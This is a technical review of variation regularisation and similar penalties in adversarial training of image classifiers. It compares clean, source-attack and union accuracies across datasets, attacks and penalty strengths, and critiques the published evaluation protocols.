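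An average depends on which attacks are included, and a few can account for most of a gain. StAdv and Recolor account for about 60% of the gain in ALR's average compared with the unpenalised network. Including the attack used in training also inflates the average. Another unpenalised network in the same paper averaged 36.28% over four attacks, but 25.14% over the three not used in training.

Union accuracy has the opposite weakness. It depends mostly on the hardest attack, so it can miss large improvements against the others. Adding attacks to the list can lower it but never raise it, so union accuracies over different lists can't be compared directly.

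In their main results, Dai and colleagues (2022) count an image as robust to a target attack only if it also survives the source attack. This fits their definition of an unseen attack, but if the source attack is stronger, the result repeats the source accuracy. One VR network, trained on ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), scored 50.80% against the source attack alone and the same against its union with either ℓ2 attacks or Recolor. The network scored 72.94% against ℓ2 attacks alone and 64.15% against Recolor alone.

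The separate results are also inconsistent with the main results. Adding the source attack can only lower accuracy, yet the CIFAR-10 network trained with VR on ℓ2 attacks scored 67.30% under Recolor combined with the source and 60.07% under Recolor alone. For the corresponding ImageNette network, the figures were 75.26% and 44.99%. The networks are the same, so the Recolor attack must have been weaker in the main results. Union accuracy over all the attacks differed by at most about 2 points between the two sets of results.

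The weaker attack probably hid a gain from VR. In the main results, VR raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under Recolor combined with the ℓ2 source only from 66.52% to 67.30%. In the experiment with one-step training, VR raised it from 33.43% to 64.44%.

### Weak points in the published protocols

Dai and colleagues (2022) tested each of their main networks at the training epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing the highest of many noisy measurements slightly overestimates accuracy. With 10,000 test images and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the bias is probably no more than about a point. This is small compared with a ten-point gain in union accuracy, but it is as large as some of the reported gains in source accuracy, such as the rise from 66.65% to 67.38% with the ℓ2 source. Choosing the epoch on a separate validation set would have avoided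 this bias.

They also ran most settings with only one random seed, the exception being the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which they trained three times. With the ℓ2 source and λ = 1, union accuracy was 11.58% with a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.52% without the penalty, so that gain is reliable. Accuracy under StAdv averaged 33.70% but varied much more, with a standard deviation of 5.27. Small differences between single runs, such as the rise in union accuracy from 2.42% to 3.48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), are weak evidence of improvement.

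The 2025 study tests StAdv and Recolor with 20 steps, only twice the number used in training. Given the 2022 Recolor result, that is too few to trust without a longer run for comparison. The study chooses each network's epoch by its accuracy on known attacks, which rightly keeps unseen attacks out of the choice. But it runs the known attacks with their training settings, so it could favour an epoch at which the network has overfitted to those settings.

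Results on unseen attacks also vary a lot within the 2025 study. Two of its CIFAR-10 networks, both trained on ℓ2 attacks without a penalty, differ by less than half a point in both clean accuracy and accuracy on the source attack. But under Recolor, one scored 44.94% and the other 33.69%. A gain of a few points on one unseen attack could easily come from the same variation.

### Choosing λ without using the test attacks

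An attack is no longer unseen if it was used to choose the regularisation strength λ. In six of the eight settings in the main results of the 2022 study, the reported λ gave the highest union accuracy of those tried. Tuning directly on the target attacks would have selected the same values, so these results may somewhat overestimate robustness to attacks that nobody anticipated.

A fairer method is to train on one attack, tune on another and keep the rest for the final test. For example, a researcher could train on ℓ2 attacks, choose λ using StAdv on validation images, and test once on Recolor, ℓ∞ and other attacks using the test images. The tuning attack should work differently from the final ones, since two attacks that both exploit JPEG compression would hardly count as separate. The researcher should also decide in advance how much clean accuracy to give up, and choose the epoch and the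 noise level σ on the same validation data.

The choice of tuning attack affects which λ is selected. With an ℓ2 source in the 2022 study, accuracy peaked at λ = 0.5 against larger ℓ2 attacks, at 0.75 against ℓ∞ attacks and at 1, the largest value tried, against StAdv. Repeating the procedure with a different tuning attack each time would show how much the final result depends on that choice.

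## What variation regularisation gains, what it costs, and how to set its strength

Variation regularisation (VR) makes adversarially trained image classifiers more robust to attacks they did not train on, but usually less accurate on unaltered images. Most of the measurements come from Dai and colleagues (2022), who trained ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, and separate ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. The training perturbations came from either an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 or an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255.

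The four target attacks were ℓ∞ with radius 12/255, ℓ2 with radius 1, StAdv and Recolor. An image counts as robust to a target attack only if the model also classifies it correctly under the source attack. Union accuracy covers the source and all four targets. The penalty applies to the logits unless stated otherwise.

### CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18

With an ℓ2 source, a penalty of λ = 1 raised union accuracy from 0.33% to 11.77% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.49% to 85.21%. Accuracy under StAdv rose from 0.76% to 34.40%, the largest gain on any single target in the main results. With an ℓ∞ source and λ = 0.5, union accuracy rose from 2.48% to 12.59%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. The gain in union accuracy was about a point smaller than with the ℓ2 source, and the drop in clean accuracy was three times as large.

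These figures come from single runs. Dai and colleagues also trained this network with three random seeds at each strength, and the table gives the averages. The table omits the Recolor attack because the weak version used here barely lowered accuracy below the source figure.

| Source | λ | Clean | Source attack | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0 | 88.29 | 67.15 | 6.77 | 35.40 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
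| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 87.39 | 68.75 | 11.56 | 39.57 | 10.31 | 5.93 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 86.07 | 68.78 | 13.13 | 41.52 | 18.71 | 8.70 |
| ℓ2 | 0.75 | 84.54 | 67.97 | 14.61 | 42.13 | 23.24 | 10.69 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 84.71 | 67.39 | 13.62 | 41.14 | 33.70 | 11.58 |
| ℓ∞ | 0 | 83.01 | 47.44 | 27.79 | 24.67 | 4.17 | 2.16 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 82.70 | 48.38 | 29.55 | 25.25 | 4.87 | 2.61 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 81.79 | 48.65 | 29.89 | 24.99 | 6.33 | 3.47 |
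| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 78.87 | 49.16 | 31.89 | 24.95 | 12.96 | 8.53 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 74.24 | 48.62 | 33.07 | 24.59 | 19.91 | 13.35 |

A moderate penalty also improves accuracy on the source attack. Accuracy peaks at λ = 0.25 to 0.5 for the ℓ2 source and at λ = 0.3 for the ℓ∞ source, about 1.7 points above the unpenalised network in each case. The standard deviation across seeds was under half a point, so this gain is probably real.

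With the ℓ2 source, the first increase in λ gives by far the best trade-off. Going from λ = 0 to 0.25 raises union accuracy by 5.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.9, while going from 0.5 to 0.75 raises union accuracy by 2.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.5. Union accuracy levels off because a different attack becomes the hardest. At low λ, almost every failure comes from StAdv, but by λ = 0.75 the ℓ∞ attack causes more failures. Raising λ to 1 therefore adds less than a point to union accuracy, even though accuracy under StAdv rises by another ten points.

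With the ℓ∞ source, StAdv remains the hardest attack as λ increases, so union accuracy keeps rising, but so does the loss of clean accuracy. Increasing λ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises union accuracy by 4.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points. Training also becomes less predictable, with a standard deviation in clean accuracy of 2.0 points at λ = 0.5, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 at lower strengths.

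The same λ penalises an ℓ∞ source much more heavily than an ℓ2 source. The unpenalised networks measured earlier had a variation of 4.90 over the ℓ∞ ball and 0.78 over the ℓ2 ball. At those values, λ = 0.5 adds 2.45 to the loss with the ℓ∞ source, while λ = 1 adds 0.78 with the ℓ2 source.

Even after these gains, an attacker who can choose among all these attacks can cause errors on about 88% of images. Union accuracy is therefore about 12%, barely above the 10% that a classifier would score by giving every image the same label. This figure understates the value of the improvement against individual attacks, especially StAdv.

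### Other networks and datasets

On the WideResNet, the last increase in λ lowered clean accuracy more than it raised union accuracy. With an ℓ∞ source, λ = 0.7 raised union accuracy from 1.10% to 14.72% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.93% to 72.73%. At λ = 0.3, union accuracy was 9.81% and clean accuracy was 83.47%. That clean accuracy is slightly higher than the ResNet-18's without a penalty, and the union accuracy is about four times as high. VGG-16 gained less. At λ = 0.1, its union accuracy rose from 4.35% to 6.83% and its clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

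On ImageNette, the ℓ2 source set is much smaller than the targets. Each image has 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels, or 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ attack of 12/255 can move it an ℓ2 distance of up to 18.3, about 37 times the source radius. The network trained without the variation penalty scored 0% under that attack. Training with the penalty at λ = 1 raised this to 9.53% and increased accuracy under StAdv from 1.27% to 18.04%, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points.

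The ℓ∞ source works much better on ImageNette. Adding the penalty with λ = 0.1 raised union accuracy from 25.68% to 31.82% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

The trade-off between clean and union accuracy was worst on CIFAR-100. With an ℓ2 source and λ = 0.75, clean accuracy fell from 60.92% to 51.53%, while union accuracy rose only from 0.40% to 3.11%. The penalty raised accuracy from 3.98% to 11.47% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 16.90% to 25.65% under ℓ2 attacks, but accuracy under StAdv reached only 5.12%, which limited union accuracy. With an ℓ∞ source and λ = 0.2, union accuracy rose by about one percentage point and clean accuracy fell by six.

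### From an ℓ∞ source to larger ℓ2 attacks

The penalty has almost no effect on accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 when the source perturbation set is an ℓ∞ ball. In the three-seed results, accuracy stays between 24.6% and 25.3% at every λ. The WideResNet's accuracy rose from 20.89% without the penalty to 22.30% at λ = 0.7, but was slightly below 20.89% at λ = 0.3.

A linear model with a single output illustrates one possible reason. With an ℓ∞ source, the penalty depends on ‖w‖₁, not ‖w‖₂. Suppose training replaces 100 weights of 0.1 with four weights of 1. Then ‖w‖₁ falls from 10 to 4, which lowers the penalty, but ‖w‖₂ doubles from 1 to 2. The model then depends heavily on a few inputs, and an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the perturbation on them. It is unclear whether deep networks do something similar.

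### Attacks further from the norm balls

Dai and colleagues also tested the two penalised CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s on quite different kinds of attack. Wasserstein attacks move brightness between pixels, within a budget that limits how much moves and how far. JPEG attacks alter the coefficients that the JPEG format stores, elastic attacks warp the image smoothly, and LPA searches for any change that is small according to a model of human vision. As before, an image must also survive the source attack.

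| Attack | ℓ2 source, λ = 0 | ℓ2 source, λ = 1 | ℓ∞ source, λ = 0 | ℓ∞ source, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, 0.007 | 45.80 | 48.32 | 26.03 | 29.50 |
| Wasserstein, 0.01 | 31.75 | 47.58 | 16.62 | 20.89 |
| ℓ∞ JPEG | 48.73 | 56.99 | 34.45 | 36.63 |
| ℓ1 JPEG | 6.42 | 21.75 | 2.32 | 7.25 |
| Elastic | 13.49 | 25.67 | 25.23 | 29.62 |
| LPA | 0.49 | 4.12 | 0.28 | 2.18 |

VR helped in all twelve comparisons. The gains were larger with the ℓ2 source, except under the weaker Wasserstein attack. When the Wasserstein budget rose from 0.007 to 0.01, the ℓ2 network trained with VR lost less than a point of accuracy, while the other three networks lost between 8 and 14 points. That small drop looks suspicious, and the attack may have failed to use the larger budget on that network. Against LPA, accuracy remained close to zero with either source.

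### Logits or features

In a separate set of runs, Dai and colleagues penalised the features that enter the final fully connected layers instead of the logits. Features and logits have different scales, so the table pairs runs with similar clean accuracy rather than equal λ.

| Dataset and source (ResNet-18) | Logits: λ | Clean | Union | Features: λ | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
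| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.25 | 87.49 | 6.11 | 2 | 86.87 | 6.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1 | 85.21 | 11.77 | 5 | 84.75 | 10.83 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 79.36 | 8.28 | 1 | 79.72 | 7.09 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 78.01 | 31.82 | 0.1 | 78.09 | 29.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 0.25 | 56.20 | 1.34 | 1 | 56.37 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 48.97 | 3.48 | 0.5 | 49.29 | 3.70 |

The logit and feature penalties perform about equally, with logits slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and features slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. With the ℓ∞ source on CIFAR-10, the feature penalty raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 from 24.94% to 26.89%, while the logit penalty gave no improvement. For ALR, the 2025 study found a clear advantage for logits, but it tried only one pair of strengths.

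No fixed ratio converts λ for the logit penalty into λ for the feature penalty. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 needed a feature penalty three to eight times as strong as the logit penalty. For VGG-16, λ = 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points when applied to the logits and by 7.4 points when applied to the features.

### Adding VR to TRADES

TRADES already penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, which alone brings some of the same benefits as VR. With an ℓ2 source on CIFAR-10, TRADES without VR scored 13.13% under the ℓ∞ target and 43.58% under the ℓ2 target. Adversarial training with VR at λ = 1 scored 13.43% and 40.74%, and its clean accuracy was lower.

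The difference is in accuracy against StAdv, which rose from 1.89% with TRADES alone to 42.05% when VR was added with λ = 2. Union accuracy rose from 1.00% to 14.67%. Clean accuracy fell by 7 points, and accuracy against the source attack fell by 4.

With an ℓ∞ source, TRADES seems to be the better base for variation regularisation (VR). TRADES with VR reached 11.78% union accuracy and 79.11% clean accuracy. Adversarial training with VR reached a slightly higher union accuracy of 12.59%, but its clean accuracy fell to 72.91%.

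In two of the ℓ∞ settings, VR may not be worth adding. On ImageNette, TRADES alone scored 78.32% on clean images and 33.32% on the union, both slightly above adversarial training with VR at λ = 0.1. On CIFAR-100, TRADES alone came within 0.2 points of VR's best union accuracy, and its clean accuracy was almost 5 points higher. Most of the published gains are over plain adversarial training, so they overstate how useful VR is to someone already using TRADES.

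### StAdv and Recolor as sources

VR also works when the source is not a norm ball. Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on StAdv with a bound of 0.03 and on Recolor with a bound of 0.04, then tested them with larger bounds of 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for Recolor. They used smaller norm-ball targets than before, with a radius of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

| Tested on | StAdv source, λ = 0 | StAdv source, λ = 0.5 | StAdv source, λ = 1 | Recolor source, λ = 0 | Recolor source, λ = 0.5 | Recolor source, λ = 1 |
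|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.94 | 83.88 | 81.24 | 94.88 | 94.18 | 94.13 |
| Source attack | 54.04 | 60.11 | 62.78 | 39.11 | 71.36 | 72.92 |
| ℓ∞ | 3.57 | 3.29 | 5.83 | 5.38 | 25.39 | 26.81 |
| ℓ2 | 5.63 | 5.66 | 9.97 | 3.07 | 19.22 | 20.03 |
| StAdv | 12.62 | 24.64 | 31.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Recolor | 3.27 | 8.60 | 13.10 | 21.75 | 64.39 | 66.02 |
| Union | 0.96 | 2.39 | 4.44 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

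Most of the transfer is to stronger versions of the attack used in training. When models were trained on StAdv and tested on the norm balls, λ = 0.5 made no difference and λ = 1 helped a little, as expected from the variation measurements for StAdv.

With Recolor as the source, variation regularisation gave large gains on everything except StAdv and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. Part of the gain came from correcting the baseline's overfitting to its ten-step training attack. Accuracy under StAdv stayed at 0.20%, so union accuracy did too. Penalising colour changes evidently does little to stabilise the network when pixels move.

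### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a broader source set, all the images within a given LPIPS distance of the original. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute that distance from a network's activations:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2,\qquad \phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right)$$

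Here ĝ_l(x) contains the activations of layer l, scaled so that the vector of channel values at each position has length 1. The layer has width w_l and height h_l, and dividing by √(w_l h_l) stops large layers from dominating.

Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of whether an original image and its attacked version looked the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. Attacks that people find equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓp distances, so one LPIPS bound can cover many attacks that no reasonable ℓp ball would cover.

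PAT alone does well on unseen attacks. A ResNet-50 trained with PAT at an LPIPS bound of 1 reached a union accuracy of 27.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.0% for ℓ∞ adversarial training and 4.6% for TRADES. But its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. Training with Jin and Rinard's random-corner penalties gave a union accuracy of 21.2% in the same tests, with similar clean accuracy.

Dai and colleagues (2022) added VR to PAT. Union accuracy in the table covers ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255, ℓ2 attacks of radius 1, StAdv and Recolor. These tests use a smaller ℓ∞ radius and a different network from the earlier ones, so the union accuracies are not comparable. LPA and PPGD (PGD within an LPIPS bound) both use a bound of 0.5 throughout.

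| Tested on | Bound 0.5, λ = 0 | Bound 0.5, λ = 0.05 | Bound 0.5, λ = 0.1 | Bound 1, λ = 0 | Bound 1, λ = 0.05 | Bound 1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.6 | 86.9 | 85.1 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 38.8 | 34.9 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| ℓ2 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| StAdv | 5.8 | 9.4 | 44.9 | 64.5 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| Recolor | 60.8 | 64.6 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
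| Union | 2.1 | 3.7 | 24.9 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 28.8 |
| PPGD | 16.2 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| LPA | 2.2 | 2.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 18.5 | 30.8 |

The most useful network is probably the one with a bound of 0.5 and λ = 0.1. VR raised its union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%, but lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points on clean images and by about 7 points each on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Its union accuracy is 2.9 points lower than that of unpenalised PAT at a bound of 1, but its clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher.

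Nearly all of that gain appears between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, and the results include no values between them or above 0.1. Such a sudden jump should be checked with repeated runs. Overfitting may be part of the explanation, as it was with Recolor. At a training bound of 0.5, LPA searches the same set that the network trained on, yet the unpenalised network scored 2.2%. PAT trains on a weaker version of LPA that takes less compute, so the network may have learned to resist only that version.

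At a bound of 1, the penalty made a clear difference only against the two LPIPS attacks, PPGD and LPA. The one-point gain in union accuracy is weak evidence, because Dai and colleagues copied the figures for the network trained without the penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues instead of retraining it.

*MultiRobustBench* ranks this last combination, PAT with VR at a bound of 1, first among 16 defences on worst-case performance. The benchmark, by Dai and colleagues (2023), uses nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It divides a defence's accuracy under each attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack, and takes the lowest ratio as the score. The combination scored only 3.30 out of 100, compared with 3.04 for PAT alone, so its first place means little.

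### Why clean accuracy falls

Nobody has established why VR reduces clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues (2022) suggest that VR makes the decision boundary smoother, which may prevent the network from fitting some images, but they did not test this. *Position* (Dai and colleagues, 2024) lists what causes the loss and how to reduce it as open questions.

Dai and colleagues (2025) connect the drop in clean accuracy to their bound on the gap between clean and union loss. The bound is consistent with the drop but doesn't explain it, because the gap can also narrow when union loss falls and clean loss stays the same. Smaller logits don't explain the drop either, since scaling all logits down by the same factor changes no prediction.

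The best experimental evidence concerns penalties similar to variation regularisation. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) identified two problems with penalising the distance between a clean image's features z and an attacked image's features z′.

The penalty can conflict with the classification loss. Reducing the distance between z and z′ pulls z′ towards z, which helps, but it also pulls z towards z′, which can damage the features the network needs to classify clean images. For over 40% of the network's parameters, the gradient of the penalty pointed against the gradient of the classification loss. Treating z as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient addresses this, because only z′ then moves.

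The other problem is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using the average and spread of the current batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so those computed from a mixed batch fit neither kind well. Giving each kind its own normalisation layers during training avoids this.

Waseda and colleagues applied both remedies to TRADES, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations. They also added a classification loss on attacked images.

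| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| Modified TRADES | 85.62 | 48.58 |
| Modified, without the constant z | 82.13 | 48.97 |
| Modified, without separate normalisation | 80.90 | 49.93 |

Clean accuracy rose by 4.4 points with no loss of robustness, and removing either remedy eliminated most or all of the gain. Much of TRADES's loss of clean accuracy therefore comes from how the penalty is implemented and is avoidable.

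It is unclear how far this applies to VR. VR compares two perturbed images, so the comparison has no clean term to hold constant, and training need not include clean images. ALR uses the clean image, so it is a more natural candidate for both remedies.

A full explanation must also account for why VR's effect on clean accuracy differs between sources. At the highest λ tried, VR lowered clean accuracy by 8.8 points with the ℓ∞ source, 5.7 with StAdv, 3.6 with ℓ2 and 0.8 with Recolor. With PAT at a bound of 1, clean accuracy rose slightly.

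### Setting λ

The experiments suggest choosing the λ that gives the highest accuracy on the source attack, although Dai and colleagues do not propose this. Accuracy on the source attack usually rises with λ and then falls, and the largest losses of clean accuracy tend to come after the peak. A trainer can find the peak using only the source attack and a set of validation images, with no knowledge of the unseen attacks. The table compares results at the peak with results at the largest λ tried, using single runs.

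| Network, dataset and source | Union, λ = 0 | λ at peak | Clean change | Union | Largest λ | Clean change | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | −2.7 | 9.25 | 1 | −3.3 | 11.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2.48 | 0.3 | −3.5 | 8.28 | 0.5 | −9.9 | 12.59 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 1.10 | 0.3 | −2.5 | 9.81 | 0.7 | −13.2 | 14.72 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4.35 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 6.83 | 0.15 | −3.5 | 7.48 |
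| ResNet-18, ImageNette, ℓ2 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | −3.7 | 6.80 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 25.68 | 0.1 | −2.6 | 31.82 | 0.2 | −7.1 | 34.22 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | −6.7 | 2.29 | 1 | −10.1 | 3.05 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 2.42 | 0.2 | −6.0 | 3.48 | 0.3 | −8.6 | 3.07 |

In seven of the eight settings, the λ at the peak gave at least 57% of the union gain from the largest λ. Its advantage in clean accuracy over the largest λ was greatest with ℓ∞ sources on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. With an ℓ2 source on CIFAR-10, that advantage was small, so a trainer who cares about StAdv might reasonably use λ = 1.

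The rule fails on ImageNette with an ℓ2 source, where even a small penalty lowers source accuracy, so following the rule would mean using no penalty. The source ball is so small that the network has little robustness left to gain inside it. In that case it is better to enlarge the source ball, or to use the largest λ that keeps the loss of clean accuracy within a chosen limit.

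## How the penalties compare against a wide range of attacks

Dai and colleagues (2025) compared four penalties by adding each to adversarial training on one attack and testing the networks against twelve. All four raised average and union accuracy. Much of the gain was on the StAdv and Recolor attacks, and the differences between penalties may be due more to their strength than their form. In broader benchmarks, the choice of training norm, architecture and data can matter at least as much as a penalty.

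### Four penalties and twelve attacks

Each network is a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with either an ℓ2 source of radius 0.5 or an ℓ∞ source of radius 8/255. The penalty strength λ is 0.2 for VR, 0.5 for ALR and Gaussian noise, and 5 for uniform noise.

Four of the attacks are ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and Recolor. The other eight come from the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues. Three of these eight are the Gabor, JPEG and Elastic attacks already described. Of the other five, Snow adds snowflakes, Wood overlays concentric waves, Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, and Pixel averages the colours within blocks. Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. PGD optimises the settings that control each effect, such as the brightness of each snowflake, instead of the pixel values.

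The table gives accuracy for the networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

| Tested on | No penalty | VR | ALR | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.53 | 82.58 | 83.18 | 78.04 | 80.65 |
| ℓ∞ (source) | 50.98 | 51.53 | 51.47 | 40.59 | 46.12 |
| ℓ2 | 59.36 | 58.36 | 58.21 | 60.28 | 59.74 |
| StAdv | 6.34 | 18.98 | 19.50 | 42.25 | 34.57 |
| Recolor | 56.27 | 62.12 | 61.02 | 70.00 | 70.49 |
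| Gabor | 68.94 | 67.18 | 68.75 | 67.06 | 68.33 |
| Snow | 36.79 | 39.22 | 37.94 | 33.40 | 35.80 |
| Pixel | 20.57 | 23.62 | 22.78 | 26.57 | 26.04 |
| JPEG | 54.02 | 54.73 | 53.89 | 60.07 | 57.28 |
| Elastic | 51.00 | 52.00 | 49.82 | 49.21 | 51.98 |
| Wood | 64.24 | 63.35 | 63.47 | 64.61 | 65.46 |
| Glitch | 75.94 | 71.72 | 73.57 | 67.08 | 70.73 |
| Kaleidoscope | 39.44 | 43.18 | 39.88 | 38.43 | 38.21 |
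| Average of the twelve | 48.66 | 50.50 | 50.02 | 51.63 | 52.06 |
| Union of the twelve | 1.31 | 5.08 | 5.52 | 8.36 | 6.28 |

The two noise penalties have the highest average and union accuracies, but they lower accuracy against the attack used in training. Uniform noise lowers this source accuracy by more than ten points, while VR and ALR leave it about the same.

Most of the gain in average accuracy comes from two attacks, StAdv and Recolor. They account for about 84% of VR's gain and more than the whole gain for each of the other three penalties, whose changes on the remaining attacks add up to a loss. The next table shows this for both sources, as changes in percentage points from the network without a penalty. The last column averages the eight ImageNet-UA attacks.

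| Source | Penalty | Clean | Source attack | Other norm | StAdv | Recolor | Eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | VR | −1.1 | +0.4 | +5.2 | +12.6 | +15.3 | +2.9 |
| ℓ2 | ALR | −1.5 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +16.7 | +17.4 | +2.1 |
| ℓ2 | Uniform | −2.7 | −3.4 | −2.0 | +25.4 | +26.5 | +1.5 |
| ℓ2 | Gaussian | −4.2 | −1.8 | +2.6 | +15.8 | +24.6 | +2.5 |
| ℓ∞ | VR | −3.0 | +0.6 | −1.0 | +12.6 | +5.9 | +0.5 |
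| ℓ∞ | ALR | −2.4 | +0.5 | −1.2 | +13.2 | +4.8 | −0.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Uniform | −7.5 | −10.4 | +0.9 | +35.9 | +13.7 | −0.6 |
| ℓ∞ | Gaussian | −4.9 | −4.9 | +0.4 | +28.2 | +14.2 | +0.4 |

Averaged over the eight ImageNet-UA attacks, VR performs slightly better than the other penalties with both sources. But with the ℓ∞ source, no penalty changes the average by more than 0.6 points, which is too little to interpret from single runs. The benefit is more general with the ℓ2 source, where the gains are 1.5 to 2.9 points.

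Glitch is the only attack under which every penalty lowers accuracy, with either source. This is probably because Glitch is weak. It lowers the accuracy of the unpenalised networks by only about ten points, so accuracy under Glitch depends mostly on clean accuracy. In all eight penalised networks, the fall under Glitch is within 1.4 points of the fall on clean images. Accuracy under Snow falls only with noise penalties on the ℓ∞ source and rises in the other six cases. Accuracy under Pixel rises in all eight networks, by 2 to 8 points.

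It is unclear why StAdv and Recolor gain so much more than the other attacks. Low starting accuracy can't fully explain it, because Recolor gains more than Pixel under every penalty, even though the unpenalised ℓ∞ network scores 56.27% under Recolor and 20.57% under Pixel. *Position* (Dai et al., 2024) describes this as a general gap in the theory, with little understanding of which other attacks a defence will resist if it resists a given one.

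### Strength or form?

The noise penalties may look better here mainly because they are stronger. With the ℓ∞ source, uniform noise gains the most accuracy under StAdv and also loses the most clean accuracy. Every penalty gains between 4.3 and 5.8 points under StAdv for each point of clean accuracy it loses, so none of the four is clearly better by that ratio. The noise penalties also reduce source accuracy.

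Another network in the same paper supports this reading. Dai and colleagues trained it on the ℓ2 source with ALR at λ = 1, twice the strength used in the four-way comparison.

| Penalty, ℓ2 source | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Recolor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALR, λ = 0.5 | 89.57 | 70.29 | 34.16 | 17.44 | 51.04 |
| ALR, λ = 1 | 89.43 | 69.84 | 34.00 | 48.23 | 65.46 |
| Uniform noise, λ = 5 | 88.34 | 66.66 | 27.41 | 26.22 | 60.22 |

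The stronger ALR network beats uniform noise in every column, although its norm-ball accuracies were measured with the full AutoAttack and those of the other two networks with only part of it. Doubling λ raised accuracy under StAdv by 31 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but some of this may be luck because each strength was run only once. A fair comparison would first tune each penalty to the same clean accuracy, which the four-way comparison does not do.

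The StAdv and Recolor gains also rest on 20-step attacks, and longer ones might reduce them, particularly for the noise penalties.

An older result makes the StAdv gains from noise more plausible. Jin and Rinard's network, which was not trained on any attacks, kept 21.2% union accuracy in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. Those tests included StAdv, so the network's accuracy under StAdv alone must have been at least 21.2%. Stability under random noise can evidently give some protection against small spatial changes, even without adversarial training.

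### How much augmentation consistency adds

Tack and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer. They trained on ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 and tested on other radii and norms, but not on attacks outside the norm balls, such as StAdv and Recolor. Their augmentation consistency penalty improved accuracy in every test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

Much of that improvement probably comes from preventing robust overfitting. Tack and colleagues also tested adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. AWP reduces overfitting too, but it does not compare outputs for different versions of an image. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at the end of training.

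| Training | Clean | Source, AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.59 | ℓ2, 1.18 | ℓ1, 7.8 | ℓ1, 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.57 | 40.43 | 52.56 | 25.68 | 45.96 | 36.85 |
| + AWP | 80.34 | 49.60 | 61.39 | 36.05 | 56.30 | 48.37 |
| + augmentation consistency | 86.45 | 48.57 | 65.81 | 36.87 | 58.66 | 50.79 |

AWP alone achieves between 67% and 93% of the consistency penalty's gain on the four unseen attacks, but its clean accuracy is six points lower.

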